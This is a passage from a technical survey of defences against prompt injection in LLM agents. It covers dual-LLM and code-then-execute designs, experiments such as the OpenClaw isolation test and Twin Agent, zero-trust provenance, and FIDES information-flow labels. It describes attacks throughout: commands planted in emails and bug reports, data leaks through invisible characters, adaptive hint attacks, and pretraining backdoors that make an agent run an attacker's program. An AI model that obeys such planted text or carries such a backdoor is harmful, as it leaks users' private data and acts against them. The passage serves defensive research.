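A corrupted answer can leak private data as well as mislead, because it can draw on everything in the quarantined model's prompt. Suppose a user asks for a reply to a stranger's email based on some of the user's recent emails. The quarantined model needs both the stranger's email and the user's private emails to draft the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a command planted in the stranger's email could make the model hide private information in the draft using invisible characters. The privileged model would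 then send the draft without having seen it.

A second problem appears in the same researchers' description of the pattern, in which the quarantined model finds an email address in untrusted text and the privileged model sends a message to whatever address the variable contains. This keeps commands away from the privileged model but lets the attacker choose the recipient. Variables protect the choice of action, but a designer still has to decide which arguments may come from untrusted text.

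Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also doesn't protect a user who pastes a stranger's text into a request, or one who is persuaded by a manipulated summary to copy private data into a website.

Some later designs use the name more loosely. In *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing multi-agent systems, the privileged model reads the quarantined model's summary of each tool result. The summary gives the privileged model more information than a variable name would, but it is free text and can contain a command.

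### Turning the request into a program

The code-then-execute pattern replaces the plan with a computer program, which the model writes before the system reads any untrusted data:

```
schedule = calendar.read(today)
body = LLM("format this data", schedule)
email.write(body, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The second line calls a model that has no tools. As before, the attacker can influence `body` but not the recipient or the sequence of calls. Unlike a simple list, a program can contain loops and conditions. For example, it could notify all of a user's regular collaborators about a holiday even if their number isn't known in advance. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, runs this kind of program in its own interpreter, which also tracks the values that untrusted data has affected.

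The sixth pattern, context minimisation, deals with attacks in the user's own prompt. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The system turns the customer's message into a database query for current offers, then deletes the message from the context before the model writes its answer. In the schedule example, the user might have pasted a stranger's text into the request. The assistant could choose its two calls and drop the request before a model writes the email. The pasted text could then no longer influence the email's wording, though it could already have influenced the choice of calls.

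An attacker can still change something under every pattern. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between control-flow hijacking, in which untrusted content adds operations to the agent's task, and outcome manipulation, in which it changes the result of operations the user wanted. Fixed plans and programs are meant to prevent hijacking. A seller who tricks a shopping agent into buying a counterfeit manipulates the outcome, even though the plan runs exactly as written. In the schedule example, a manipulated outcome is tolerable if the boss reads the email with ordinary scepticism. It would be much worse if the plan were to pay an invoice with a falsified account number.

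### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

Fixing the actions in advance is possible only if somebody can know them in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define this precisely. They treat a task as a user's request, a list of tools and a set *D* of possible states of the data, such as all the mailboxes the user might have. For each state *d*, let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that would complete the task, ignoring any queries to the model along the way. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for every state:

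⋂<sub>*d* ∈ *D*</sub> *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅

If no sequence works for every state, the task is data-dependent.

Sending the schedule is data-independent. The assistant follows the same steps to read, format and send the calendar regardless of its contents, because those contents are stored in a variable. Willison's original example of a task he wanted an assistant to do was adding the action items from a colleague's email to his to-do list. That task is data-independent for the same reason, but carrying out the items is not, because the steps depend on the items themselves.

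A simpler data-dependent task from Costa and colleagues is to check the latest three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. No fixed list of calls is correct for every mailbox, because whether to create an event depends on what the emails contain. A better model therefore cannot solve this by planning more carefully.

Costa and colleagues classified all 97 user tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark:

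| Setting | Data-independent, variables suffice | Data-independent, quarantined model needed | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

About 20 of the 97 tasks are data-dependent. Many of the banking tasks, for instance, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email and calendar assistant should let untrusted data determine its choice of actions. This is consistent with the task counts, because the workspace setting, the closest to such an assistant, has the smallest share of data-dependent tasks.

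Hiding data in variables can keep an agent from completing its tasks. Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to test a planner that hid all untrusted data in variables and had no quarantined model. Without attacks, it completed 57.4% of the banking tasks and 38.1% of the Slack tasks, compared with 98.8% and 93.3% for an ordinary agent. When the agents were attacked, the researchers counted 152 real hijackings of the ordinary agent and none of the planner. Some of the failed tasks were impossible without seeing the data, but the model also mixed up variable names, so newer models may fail less often.

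**Programs with branches.** A program can handle the meeting request with an "if" statement. The data then determines which path the program takes but cannot change the program itself. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies this idea to agents that operate a web browser. A planner that has not seen the screen writes out the possible branches. Quarantined models then select a branch by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the login page is open. An attacker who fools a quarantined model can therefore influence which branch runs but cannot add a new one.

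Even branches do not help if the untrusted text has to specify the actions. Chow and colleagues give the example of opening an email from the user's boss and doing whatever it says. They cite an analysis that found no such tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Ordinary code could do 81% of the tasks, such as putting the highest-rated headphones under $200 in a shopping cart. The other 19% also needed a model without tools to interpret text, such as product reviews. Costa and colleagues count 20 data-dependent tasks in AgentDojo, but they use a broader definition that includes any task that needs a branch. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks with clear instructions and checkable results, while real users may delegate more loosely.

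Chow and colleagues' agent, Baya, writes a Python program for each request before it opens the live website. It completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks, while an ordinary agent that could use both a browser and an API completed 66.7%. On a separate security benchmark, no attack hijacked Baya, but 16.2% succeeded against the ordinary agent. Baya took 327 seconds, compared with 87 for the ordinary agent.

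These results show that an agent can plan first without becoming less capable, but the researchers had to build a documented list of operations for each website by hand. Baya cannot perform an operation missing from the list. They also had to restrict the error reports that Baya uses to repair a failed program, because an error message can contain an attacker's text. Their security result covers only hijacking, as they leave outcome manipulation out of scope.

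**Restricted answers.** Some tasks require the privileged model to know something about the untrusted content. To fix a software bug, for example, it needs information from the bug report. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), the quarantined model can send the privileged model whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. For a bug report, it can send the type of bug, the relevant file's number in an index and the lines to look at. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, uses similar restricted answers and also labels each variable by the source of its contents.

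An attacker who can supply only a line number cannot use it to write a command, but can still supply the wrong number. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading information from their threat model, although some of their designs limit its effect. Their shopping agent scores each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. The privileged model receives only the median of each score across the reviews, so a single hostile review usually has little influence. Someone who can post most of the reviews could still determine the result.

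### An experiment with isolated agents

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested how much protection isolation adds to a simpler defence, structured messages. They used the open-source agent OpenClaw and took their attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which contestants wrote emails to make an assistant send an unauthorised message. They kept the submissions that had succeeded in the challenge's first phase and removed duplicates, which reduced 461,640 submissions to 22,899. They ran these against a single OpenClaw agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and 649 (2.83%) succeeded. They then tested three defences against those 649.

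The first defence kept the single agent but had it turn each email into a structured summary with fields for the sender, subject, body summary and any action items. The second divided the work between two agents. A reader saw the emails but could only store a summary, and an actor could send email but saw only that summary. The third defence combined the first two.

| Design | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
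|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 of 649 | 100% |
| Structured messages only | 92 of 649 | 14.18% |
| Isolated agents only | 2 of 649 | 0.31% |
| Both | 0 of 649 | 0% |

Structured messages did worst in the scenario where the attacker wanted budget figures from the user's mailbox, with 28.3% of attacks succeeding. Neither design with isolated agents let any of those attacks succeed.

The 100% for the single agent follows from how Cheng and Tsao chose the attacks, and it probably exaggerates the benefit of all three defences. The same email may work on one run and fail on the next, so some of the 649 would probably have failed on a second run even with no defence. In the extreme case, if all 22,899 emails had the same 2.83% chance of working, a second run of the 649 would produce only about 18 successes. The defences can still be compared with each other, because all three faced the same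 emails. The difference between 92 successes and 2 is good evidence that isolation provided most of the protection, while the difference between 2 and 0 is too small to show that structured messages add anything.

The result also depends partly on the model's behavior, not just on the division of tools. The reader could not send email, but the actor could, and it read summaries that the reader had derived from the attack. In the combined design, 63.7% of the injections left some trace in these summaries. Cheng and Tsao had written a filter to detect such traces, but during the experiment it recorded them without blocking them. The attacks failed because the actor did not act on the traces. If the reader had passed on variables instead of summaries, as in Willison's original pattern, the actor would not have read any text derived from the attack.

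A fixed set of attacks cannot show how well the design would resist an attacker who knew about it. The contestants wrote their emails to fool other assistants, based on older models, and had no reason to make a command survive being summarised by one agent and read by another. An attacker who knew the format might write an email whose accurate summary would still contain the command, with the unauthorised message listed as an action item. Cheng and Tsao did not test adaptive attacks. To rule out every attack, a designer needs an argument about what the software permits, which is much harder to make once free text passes between the agents.

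### Restoring the context that separation removes

Strict separation can also leave the privileged model with too little information to do its job. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Twin Agent* on 232 bug-fixing tasks, with commands planted in the bug reports. The privileged model in their strictly separated agent received nothing from the report, and the agent fixed none of the bugs. This is an extreme version of separation, since Jacob and colleagues' earlier design would have let the model receive file and line numbers. Planning first also suits debugging poorly, because a programmer debugs by running a test, looking at what failed and thinking again.

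Hu and colleagues pass the privileged model only what it needs for its next step. An unprivileged model, the Explore Agent, reads the bug report and sends hints to the privileged one, the Safe Agent, which can change the code but cannot read the report. The Explore Agent also sees everything the Safe Agent has done so far, so instead of summarising the whole report, it sends a hint of at most 100 characters about what is still missing, such as where to look next. A detector screens each hint for injections, and the Safe Agent has instructions to treat hints as background information.

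| Test and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Ordinary agent | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Strict separation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ordinary agent | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

CaMeL had fewer retries in this test than in its designers' own, where it completed about 35% of tasks. On AgentDojo, where Hu and colleagues allowed hints of 200 characters, Twin Agent's average does not show how far it fell behind the ordinary agent on Slack tasks. It completed 66.7% of them, while the ordinary agent completed 90.5%. On bug fixing, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent.

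The attacks in the table are fixed, but Hu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on the bug-fixing agent. They used another model to search for short hints that might persuade the Safe Agent to delete a file or write a secret code to a new file. They then planted a command in the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy one of these hints word for word, which it did every time in a separate test. Over complete tasks, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 (4.7% of the total). When the researchers ran those 11 cases five more times each, none of the attacks worked, so success seems to have been largely a matter of chance. An attacker who can file many reports could therefore still succeed occasionally.

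Twin Agent therefore does not satisfy Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' rule. Its security depends on the assumption that short injections rarely fool strong models, and Hu and colleagues say it offers no formal guarantee. When they varied the maximum hint length from 50 to 200 characters, longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but also made the optimised attacks more successful.

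## Treating all ingested content as untrusted

Separating instructions from data works only if the software can identify untrusted text. Zero trust, which originally applied to access requests in network security, provides a rule for doing this.

### From requests to content

Companies used to defend their networks mainly at the edge, with a firewall to keep outsiders away. Anyone logged in on the internal network could reach many files and services, so an attacker who got inside could move easily from one machine to another. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) describes the alternative of assuming that an attacker is already on the network. A request from a computer in the office must meet the same security requirements as a request from anywhere else. Permission to use one resource does not extend to others, and it covers only what the task needs.

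NIST calls an area an "implicit trust zone" if everyone in it is trusted because they passed the same checkpoint. In its airport example, passengers who have gone through security mix with staff and aircrew in the boarding area, and the checkpoint can impose no further rules on them. Zero trust makes these zones as small as possible by moving the checks closer to whatever needs protection.

An agent's context is also an implicit trust zone if the system stops checking text after letting it in. But checking each request as NIST describes would not prevent prompt injection. When Microsoft's triage agent tries to publish the file of passwords, the request comes from the right program, on the right machine, with valid credentials. The attacker only wrote a bug report. The system therefore has to establish whose text may have influenced a request and whether that text was allowed to influence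 it.

Authentication, or checking that people are who they claim to be, is also less informative for an agent than for a network. A colleague with a verified account may forward a supplier's email that contains a planted command, or copy a paragraph from a hostile website into a report. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that authentication establishes where content came from, not whether it is safe or correct, so an agent should not automatically trust authenticated content.

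The Frontier Model Forum suggests limiting an email agent to messages from trusted senders. This would keep out most strangers, but not a command in a message that a trusted sender forwards or one sent from a hijacked account. The Forum also suggests letting the agent send mail only to approved recipients. That limit would still apply in both cases because it does not depend on who wrote the text.

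### Who can write to an agent's context

Most of the channels through which an agent takes in text are open to people its user has never met:

| Point of entry | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's owner and, on many sites, anyone who leaves a comment or review |
| Email and calendar invitations | Anyone who knows the user's address |
| Retrieved company documents | Staff and contractors, and anyone whose text they copy or file |
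| Tool results | The tool's operator and anyone who supplied the records it returns |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's provider |
| Stored memory | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it has read |
| Other agents' output | Those agents, and indirectly anyone whose text they have read |

**Web pages.** Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*) looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found them on 3.4%. An agent that trusts everything on a newspaper's website because it trusts the newspaper also trusts text written by commenters.

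A company's own files are the closest equivalent of the office network, and designers are tempted to trust them for the same reason. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a labelling scheme for GitHub that trusts files and issues from private repositories but not those from public ones. This is probably right for most private files, since outsiders cannot write to them directly, but the label depends on where the text is stored. If a programmer copies a customer's bug report into a private issue, the customer's words become trusted. Microsoft's documentation for FIDES, its labelling system for agents, likewise gives an internal database as an example of trusted data, yet much of a customer-service database is text that customers typed.

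The model reads tool descriptions before it calls any tool, because they explain what each tool does and how to use it. They are instructions the agent has to follow to some extent. A malicious provider could write a description saying that every call must include the contents of some private file. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers maintain directories of vetted tools and let users test others in isolation before giving them real data. Vetting is a reason to trust a tool, but it may not cover changes the provider makes later.

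Text in an agent's memory looks like the agent's own notes, even if a web page prompted the agent to write it, as happened in an attack on ChatGPT's memory feature. The agent may act on a false note long after the page has disappeared. Saved conversations carry a similar risk, and Microsoft lists stores of chat history among the trust boundaries that developers should consider. Another agent's output needs the same caution, because even a well-built agent may pass on a command it found in an email.

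**Training data.** Developers train models on public web pages, so an attacker can also reach a model before anyone builds an agent with it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This took 250 poisoned documents at every size, and 100 were too few. Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment aimed at a random page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set, so an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Quality filters may not help much, since *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that published poisoning attacks pass them about as often as clean text. A harmful action seems harder to plant than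 gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 4 billion parameters to download and run an attacker's program when it saw a rare string of characters. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the agent did so at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of test prompts, even after later training on clean data. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure was 1.4%. When the trigger was an ordinary file path, it was 92.7% with 0.1% poisoned. Success also rose with model size. No label in the context can reveal a backdoor in the model's weights, so the researchers recommend checking the sources of training data and restricting what the finished agent can run.

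### Assigning provenance

The provenance of a piece of content is the record of where it came from. The software has to assign it when the content enters the system, and every later check relies on that assignment. Narisetty and colleagues therefore call provenance assignment the trusted computing base of every labelling scheme. They found it under-specified in all the systems they surveyed, and expect it to be where real deployments fail.

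Deciding how much text should share a label is difficult. The simplest method gives one label to everything a tool returns. But a report from GitHub contains a number that the site generated as well as a title and body that a stranger wrote, and an email search may return messages from both the user and strangers. FIDES lets a tool label each item in its result separately, and Microsoft's prototype for remote tools can label individual fields. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a web agent could label text by the site it came from. This would be easy, but an article and the comments below it would get the same label. Finer labels let the agent use more of what it reads, but they require more code in which a developer can make a mistake.

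Developers can also infer labels from what a tool's provider declares about it. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools, a provider can declare whether a tool deals with the "open world", meaning outside sources such as the web. Microsoft proposes treating the results of all tools declared open-world as untrusted. This saves developers from writing rules for each tool, but a dishonest provider could make a false declaration.

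Even with careful software, some content is hard to classify.

The usual threat model treats pasted text as trusted because the user entered it, even when a stranger wrote it. An interface could mark pasted passages as separate items, but the marking would not show what the user wants done with them. Someone who pastes a recipe and asks for a shopping list wants the agent to extract information. If they paste installation instructions and write "do this", they want the agent to follow them, though they may not have read them closely.

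*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that avoids the classification by treating the model and everything it reads, including the user's prompt, as untrusted. GAAP stores private details separately under names such as "date of birth", and the user's prompts use these names instead of the details. When the agent tries to send a detail to an outside company, GAAP checks whether the user has agreed to share that detail with that company. If not, it asks the user and records the answer for next time.

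GAAP blocked every attempt to leak data in the team's tests and reduced the share of tasks completed by at most 10%. It protects confidentiality but not integrity, so a pasted command could still make the agent cancel a flight if the airline already had permission to see the data involved. GAAP also has to trust the user's answers to its questions and the annotations that describe who will see the data sent to each tool. Still, answering a specific question about a passport number gives clearer consent than pasting in a page of text.

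When a colleague sends a signed file, the signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the colleague wrote every sentence or that nobody else has the key. A signature can still be a good reason for a limited exception. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of signed API documentation from a known maintainer, which might justify a more permissive rule. The exception must come from an authorised policy, and the system must continue to check the agent's actions.

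Endorsement is a decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. For example, a company could endorse its signed expenses manual for choosing which form an agent fills in, but not for choosing the bank account that receives the money. The signature helps the software confirm that it has the right manual, while the company's policy determines what the manual may influence.

When an agent summarises an untrusted page, the page's author may have influenced any word of the summary, even though the agent wrote it. Microsoft therefore treats anything derived from an untrusted source as untrusted, and FIDES applies this even to a summary by a quarantined model. Cheng and Tsao's OpenClaw experiment supports the rule, since most of the injections left some trace in the agent's summaries.

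Graf and colleagues found something similar when they tested how well planted text survives rewriting by a model, a step some developers use to prepare training data. Rewriting removed the less natural material, such as strings meant to trigger gibberish, but about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived. A summary may therefore be less likely to contain an obvious command but still repeat the attacker's false account number. If the agent saves the summary to memory, it has to save the label too, or it will treat the page's claims as its own knowledge in the next session.

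### What happens when a label is missing

Developers will sometimes forget to label a tool, so the default matters. FIDES gives each piece of content an integrity label, which is trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which records how private it is. When Microsoft released it as an experimental feature in May 2026, a tool with no label counted as trusted and public, which is the reverse of zero trust. If a developer added a tool for reading web pages and forgot to label it, FIDES would have treated every page as trusted. Microsoft acknowledged that the default could be stricter and asked developers for their views.

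The default has since changed. In its current documentation, Microsoft describes the output of an unlabelled tool as untrusted and public, so a forgotten label "fails closed rather than open". But a content item without its own label still counts as trusted and public, which Microsoft considers safe for data the developer controls.

Under a second rule in the documentation, the result of an unlabelled tool takes its label from the tool's inputs. This works for a tool that translates or shortens text, but it would be wrong for one that fetches a web page, because the address might come from the user while the page comes from a stranger. The documentation doesn't make clear which rule takes precedence, so a developer would be wise to label every tool that brings in data.

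The new default is also strict only about integrity. For confidentiality it uses "public", the least restrictive label, which is wrong for a tool that reads secrets. Suppose the triage agent's developer forgets to label the output of `read_file` as private. The rule for `post_comment` blocks only private material, and the stolen passwords would count as public, so under the documented rules a comment containing them would go through. A default of untrusted and private would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from publishing harmless material until someone labelled it.

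Strict defaults cause false alarms. In FIDES, one untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops that item, so an unlabelled tool that only reports the time could prevent the agent from writing a file an hour later. But the developer will notice the blocked task and can add the missing label. With a permissive default, everything appears to work until an attacker finds the omission. FIDES can also record what it would have blocked without blocking it, so developers can find many of these mistakes before turning on enforcement.

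### What an agent can still do with untrusted content

Under zero trust, an agent can use untrusted content to inform an answer, as long as that content cannot authorise an action. In Microsoft's words, untrusted content "can still be useful, it just can't drive control flow". Similarly, a zero-trust network grants access all the time, but checks each request first. An agent that ignored everything it read would be useless, because it could not summarise an email, compare prices or look up how to use an unfamiliar service.

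After reading a stranger's bug report, the triage agent can still classify the problem, summarise it and post a public reply, provided it has not also read anything private. It cannot change a file, because the developer has set `write_file` to refuse whenever untrusted content is in the context. But the developer supplied that tool so that the agent could correct obvious typos, and the agent is likely to learn about typos from strangers' reports. The developer has to either give up these corrections or have a person approve each one. The objection is therefore partly right, even though most of the agent's work can continue.

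Users sometimes want an agent to act on untrusted content, such as by adding meeting requests from email to a calendar. One way to reconcile this with zero trust is to separate the permission from the details. The user's instruction permits the agent to create calendar entries, and the email supplies the date and title. A hostile email could then add a false appointment, but could not make the agent forward the user's files. Most people would accept the risk of a false calendar entry but not of a false payment.

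Existing systems usually handle such cases by asking the user to approve the action. Narisetty and colleagues object that attackers can deceive the user, and that people tire of frequent requests and stop reading them. In their view, the deepest open problem in the area is that nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks can be made secure.

Content that only informs an answer can also do harm. If a planted email leads an agent to report that a supplier has changed banks, the user may pay the new account themselves, and no check on the agent's tool calls will prevent the payment. The agent could reduce this risk by showing that the claim came from an unverified email, but only if the system has recorded the source.

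## Tracking where data came from and blocking unsafe actions

Once a system has recorded the source of each piece of content, it can use that record to decide which actions to allow. The established technique is information-flow control, which attaches labels to data, keeps them attached as programs combine and transform the data, and checks them before allowing an action. This can restrict how data is used after a program gains access to it, which ordinary access control does not do. Anderson's reference monitor, for example, can decide whether a program may open a file, but its list of authorised uses does not restrict where the contents go afterwards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about sandboxes, which control whether an agent can reach some information but not how it uses that information.

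Dorothy Denning set out the general theory in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Every piece of data belongs to a security class, and the designer specifies which classes may flow into which others. A combining rule gives the class of anything computed from several inputs, so nobody has to classify each result by hand. Denning was mainly concerned with secrecy. Kenneth Biba applied similar rules to integrity in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), to prevent unreliable data from corrupting something important. Under one of Biba's policies, a program's integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. FIDES, the Microsoft system from 2025 that hides untrusted text in variables, applies a similar rule to an agent's context.

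### Two labels and a rule for combining them

FIDES labels data by confidentiality and integrity. In the simplest version, data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. Trusted, public data restricts the agent least, and untrusted, secret data restricts it most.

A more precise confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, while B, C and D may read another. A summary of the two could reveal something from either, so only people who may read both documents should see it:

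{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The symbol ⊔ stands for the join of two labels, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. An integrity label can similarly list everyone who may have written the data. The join of two such labels is the union of their lists, because anyone on either list could have contributed to the result. As an agent combines more data, the list of permitted readers can only shrink and the list of possible writers can only grow. On the two-value scales, anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and anything derived from both public and secret data is secret.

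In a Microsoft example that involves no attacker, Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in an inbox. One email, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not yet authorised to see them. Priya's email has the readers {Alex, Priya} and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both, only people on both lists may read its reply. Alex is the only one, so the agent cannot send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, he would be on both lists and the agent could send it.

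The surrounding software tracks the labels, so the model cannot change them. When the model produces a reply or a tool call, FIDES gives it the join of the labels on everything in the context. A tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments, any stored data the tool may have read, and any new material it brings in. This rule is deliberately conservative, because a model mixes all its inputs and the software cannot tell which ones affected a particular word. Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive method, in which the system works out which messages influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. The new answer can have a less restrictive label, but the method adds another analysis that has to be right, besides the labels and the software that propagates them, which are already part of the trusted computing base.

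### Two rules for tool calls

FIDES checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies, which need different information.

The trusted-action rule permits a consequential action only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. In its strictest form, the rule also requires every argument of the call to be trusted. OpenAI similarly advises businesses to prevent untrusted context from authorising consequential actions by itself.

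The permitted-flow rule applies to tools that send data out. It permits a call only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *R* is the set of people who would receive the data and *S* is the set of people who may read it. For an email, *R* contains the recipients, and for a group chat message, it contains everyone in the group.

The permitted-flow rule limits what an attacker can learn, but it does not prevent prompt injection on its own. A planted command could still make an agent delete a file or pay the attacker, because neither action has to reveal anything secret. It could also make the agent send a misleading message to someone who is allowed to read everything in it.

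The trusted-action rule prevents untrusted text from triggering these actions, but it allows leaks that start in a trusted context. Costa and colleagues argue that we can assume such leaks are intentional, because no attacker could have influenced the decision. This is reasonable if a user tells the agent to send a confidential draft to a journalist, but less convincing when the model makes a mistake. If Alex's company labels email from colleagues as trusted, the rule would allow the agent to send Marco the sales figures, even though nobody wanted it to.

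Developers can require both rules to hold or accept either one. Microsoft accepts either in an example policy for posting to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat service. The call goes ahead if the context is trusted or if every member of the channel is already allowed to read the message. Otherwise, the software asks the user and lists the people who would gain access. Security researchers call this robust declassification, because secrets can leave the system but an attacker cannot trigger their release. Requiring both rules would also catch mistakes made in a trusted context, but it would block more messages that the user wants to send.

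### The triage agent, label by label

Microsoft's software for building agents uses three levels of confidentiality: public, private and user identity, which covers personal details and credentials. The context is as confidential as the most confidential item the model has read during the run, and it is untrusted if any of those items is untrusted. Each tool can declare which contexts it accepts. In the triage agent, `write_file` cannot run in an untrusted context, and `post_comment` cannot run in one more confidential than public.

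The attack from the malicious bug report then proceeds as follows:

| Step | Label on new content | Context afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for help with an issue | trusted, public | trusted, public | none needed |
| `read_issue` fetches the report | untrusted, public | untrusted, public | allowed |
| `read_file` fetches the passwords | trusted, private | untrusted, private | allowed |
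| `post_comment` tries to publish them | none | untrusted, private | refused |

The complaint and the planted command get the same label because they arrive in one tool result. The model may then obey the command and request the file of passwords. FIDES allows this because reading the file does not send anything out. The file's contents are trusted because they come from the project itself, but the context remains untrusted after the model reads them. It is now also private, so FIDES blocks any call to `post_comment`, which requires a public context. If the planted command had told the agent to overwrite a configuration file, FIDES would have blocked the call to `write_file` because the context was untrusted.

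An untrusted report probably does not by itself prevent the agent from commenting, although Microsoft's announcement is unclear on this. The example code gives `post_comment` only a confidentiality limit, and the step-by-step account in Microsoft's documentation attributes the call's refusal to the private file. In that account, `read_file`, which also has no integrity setting, runs after the untrusted report has entered the context. However, one sentence in the announcement describes FIDES as refusing the `post_comment` call "while any untrusted content is still in scope", which would mean the agent could never reply to a stranger's report without approval.

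However, the documented configuration includes a list of tools that may run in an untrusted context, containing only `read_issue`. The list would seem unnecessary if every tool without an integrity setting could run anyway. A developer who depends on either behaviour should set it explicitly on each tool and test it.

If comments are allowed, an attacker can still influence what the agent posts in public. A planted command might make it insult a contributor or post a link to malicious software under the project's name. An integrity restriction on `post_comment` would prevent this, but the agent would then need approval for every reply to a stranger, and such replies are much of its job.

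The confidentiality labels can also block harmless actions. The developer gave the agent `read_file` partly so that it could quote source code in its replies, but the example labels everything that tool returns as private. Once the agent has looked up a line of code, it cannot post a comment without approval, even if the code is already public. The developer could fix this by labelling published source files as public and keeping the private label for files such as the one with the passwords.

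### Why one item restricts the rest of a run

A context's label never becomes less restrictive as the agent reads more. If the agent has read a stranger's email, a strict system has to block even an update to an unrelated file, because it cannot rule out that the email influenced the update. Deleting the email from the context may not solve the problem, since the model may already have written something based on it.

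This can prevent a capable agent from completing most of its tasks. When Costa and colleagues added label checks to an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, the share of AgentDojo's Slack tasks that it completed fell from 93.3% to 20.0%, even with no attacks. Several methods can reduce this loss, each by either keeping data with restrictive labels out of the context or changing those labels.

FIDES builds on the dual LLM pattern, but it hides data from the planner in a variable only if that data would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner might see the trusted fields of an email while the subject and body remain in variables. The policy can also set different rules for each argument of a tool call. For example, to send a summary of some emails, the agent must choose the tool and the recipient in a trusted context, but the message can be a variable containing untrusted text.

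When the planner needs to know something about the hidden text, a quarantined model can give it a restricted answer, and FIDES can record the format of that answer in the answer's label. A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit of information, a choice from a list can carry more, and free text can carry more still, so a policy can treat them differently.

A user might ask an assistant to check three emails for a meeting invitation and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner stores the emails in a variable and uses the quarantined model to check them for an invitation. The quarantined model returns one bit, yes or no. If yes, the planner has it extract the details into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it. Untrusted data has still influenced the planner's decision, but Costa and colleagues consider this acceptable because a single yes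 or no is unlikely to carry an injection.

The limit applies to each answer, but not to their combined effect. With *k* yes-or-no answers, an attacker can select among up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> outcomes, or more than a million after 20 answers. The attacker still cannot write a command, but could gain considerable control over a program with many branches. A careful policy would therefore limit both the number of answers and their size.

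Data no longer makes the context untrusted once a person or an authorised policy has **endorsed** it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email listing ten jobs, each of which requires a consequential action. If the agent opens the email without endorsement, the context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten separate calls. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can do all ten jobs after that one interruption.

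But endorsing a document is a bigger decision than approving an action. If an attacker has slipped an eleventh job into the list and the user misses it, the agent will treat it as trusted and carry it out. Approving each job separately would have given the user another chance to notice it. Endorsement works best for short texts that the user can read in full, or for sources that someone has good reason to trust.

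**Declassification** is the equivalent for confidentiality. It makes a label less restrictive so that more people may read the data. For instance, a system might declassify location data after anonymising it. Kolluri and colleagues decided against offering general declassification in their agent, Prudentia, because whether private data should be revealed usually depends on who will receive it and why. A person might be happy to send their passport number to an airline without wanting it made public, for example. They have the user approve each call instead.

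### What explicit secrecy guarantees

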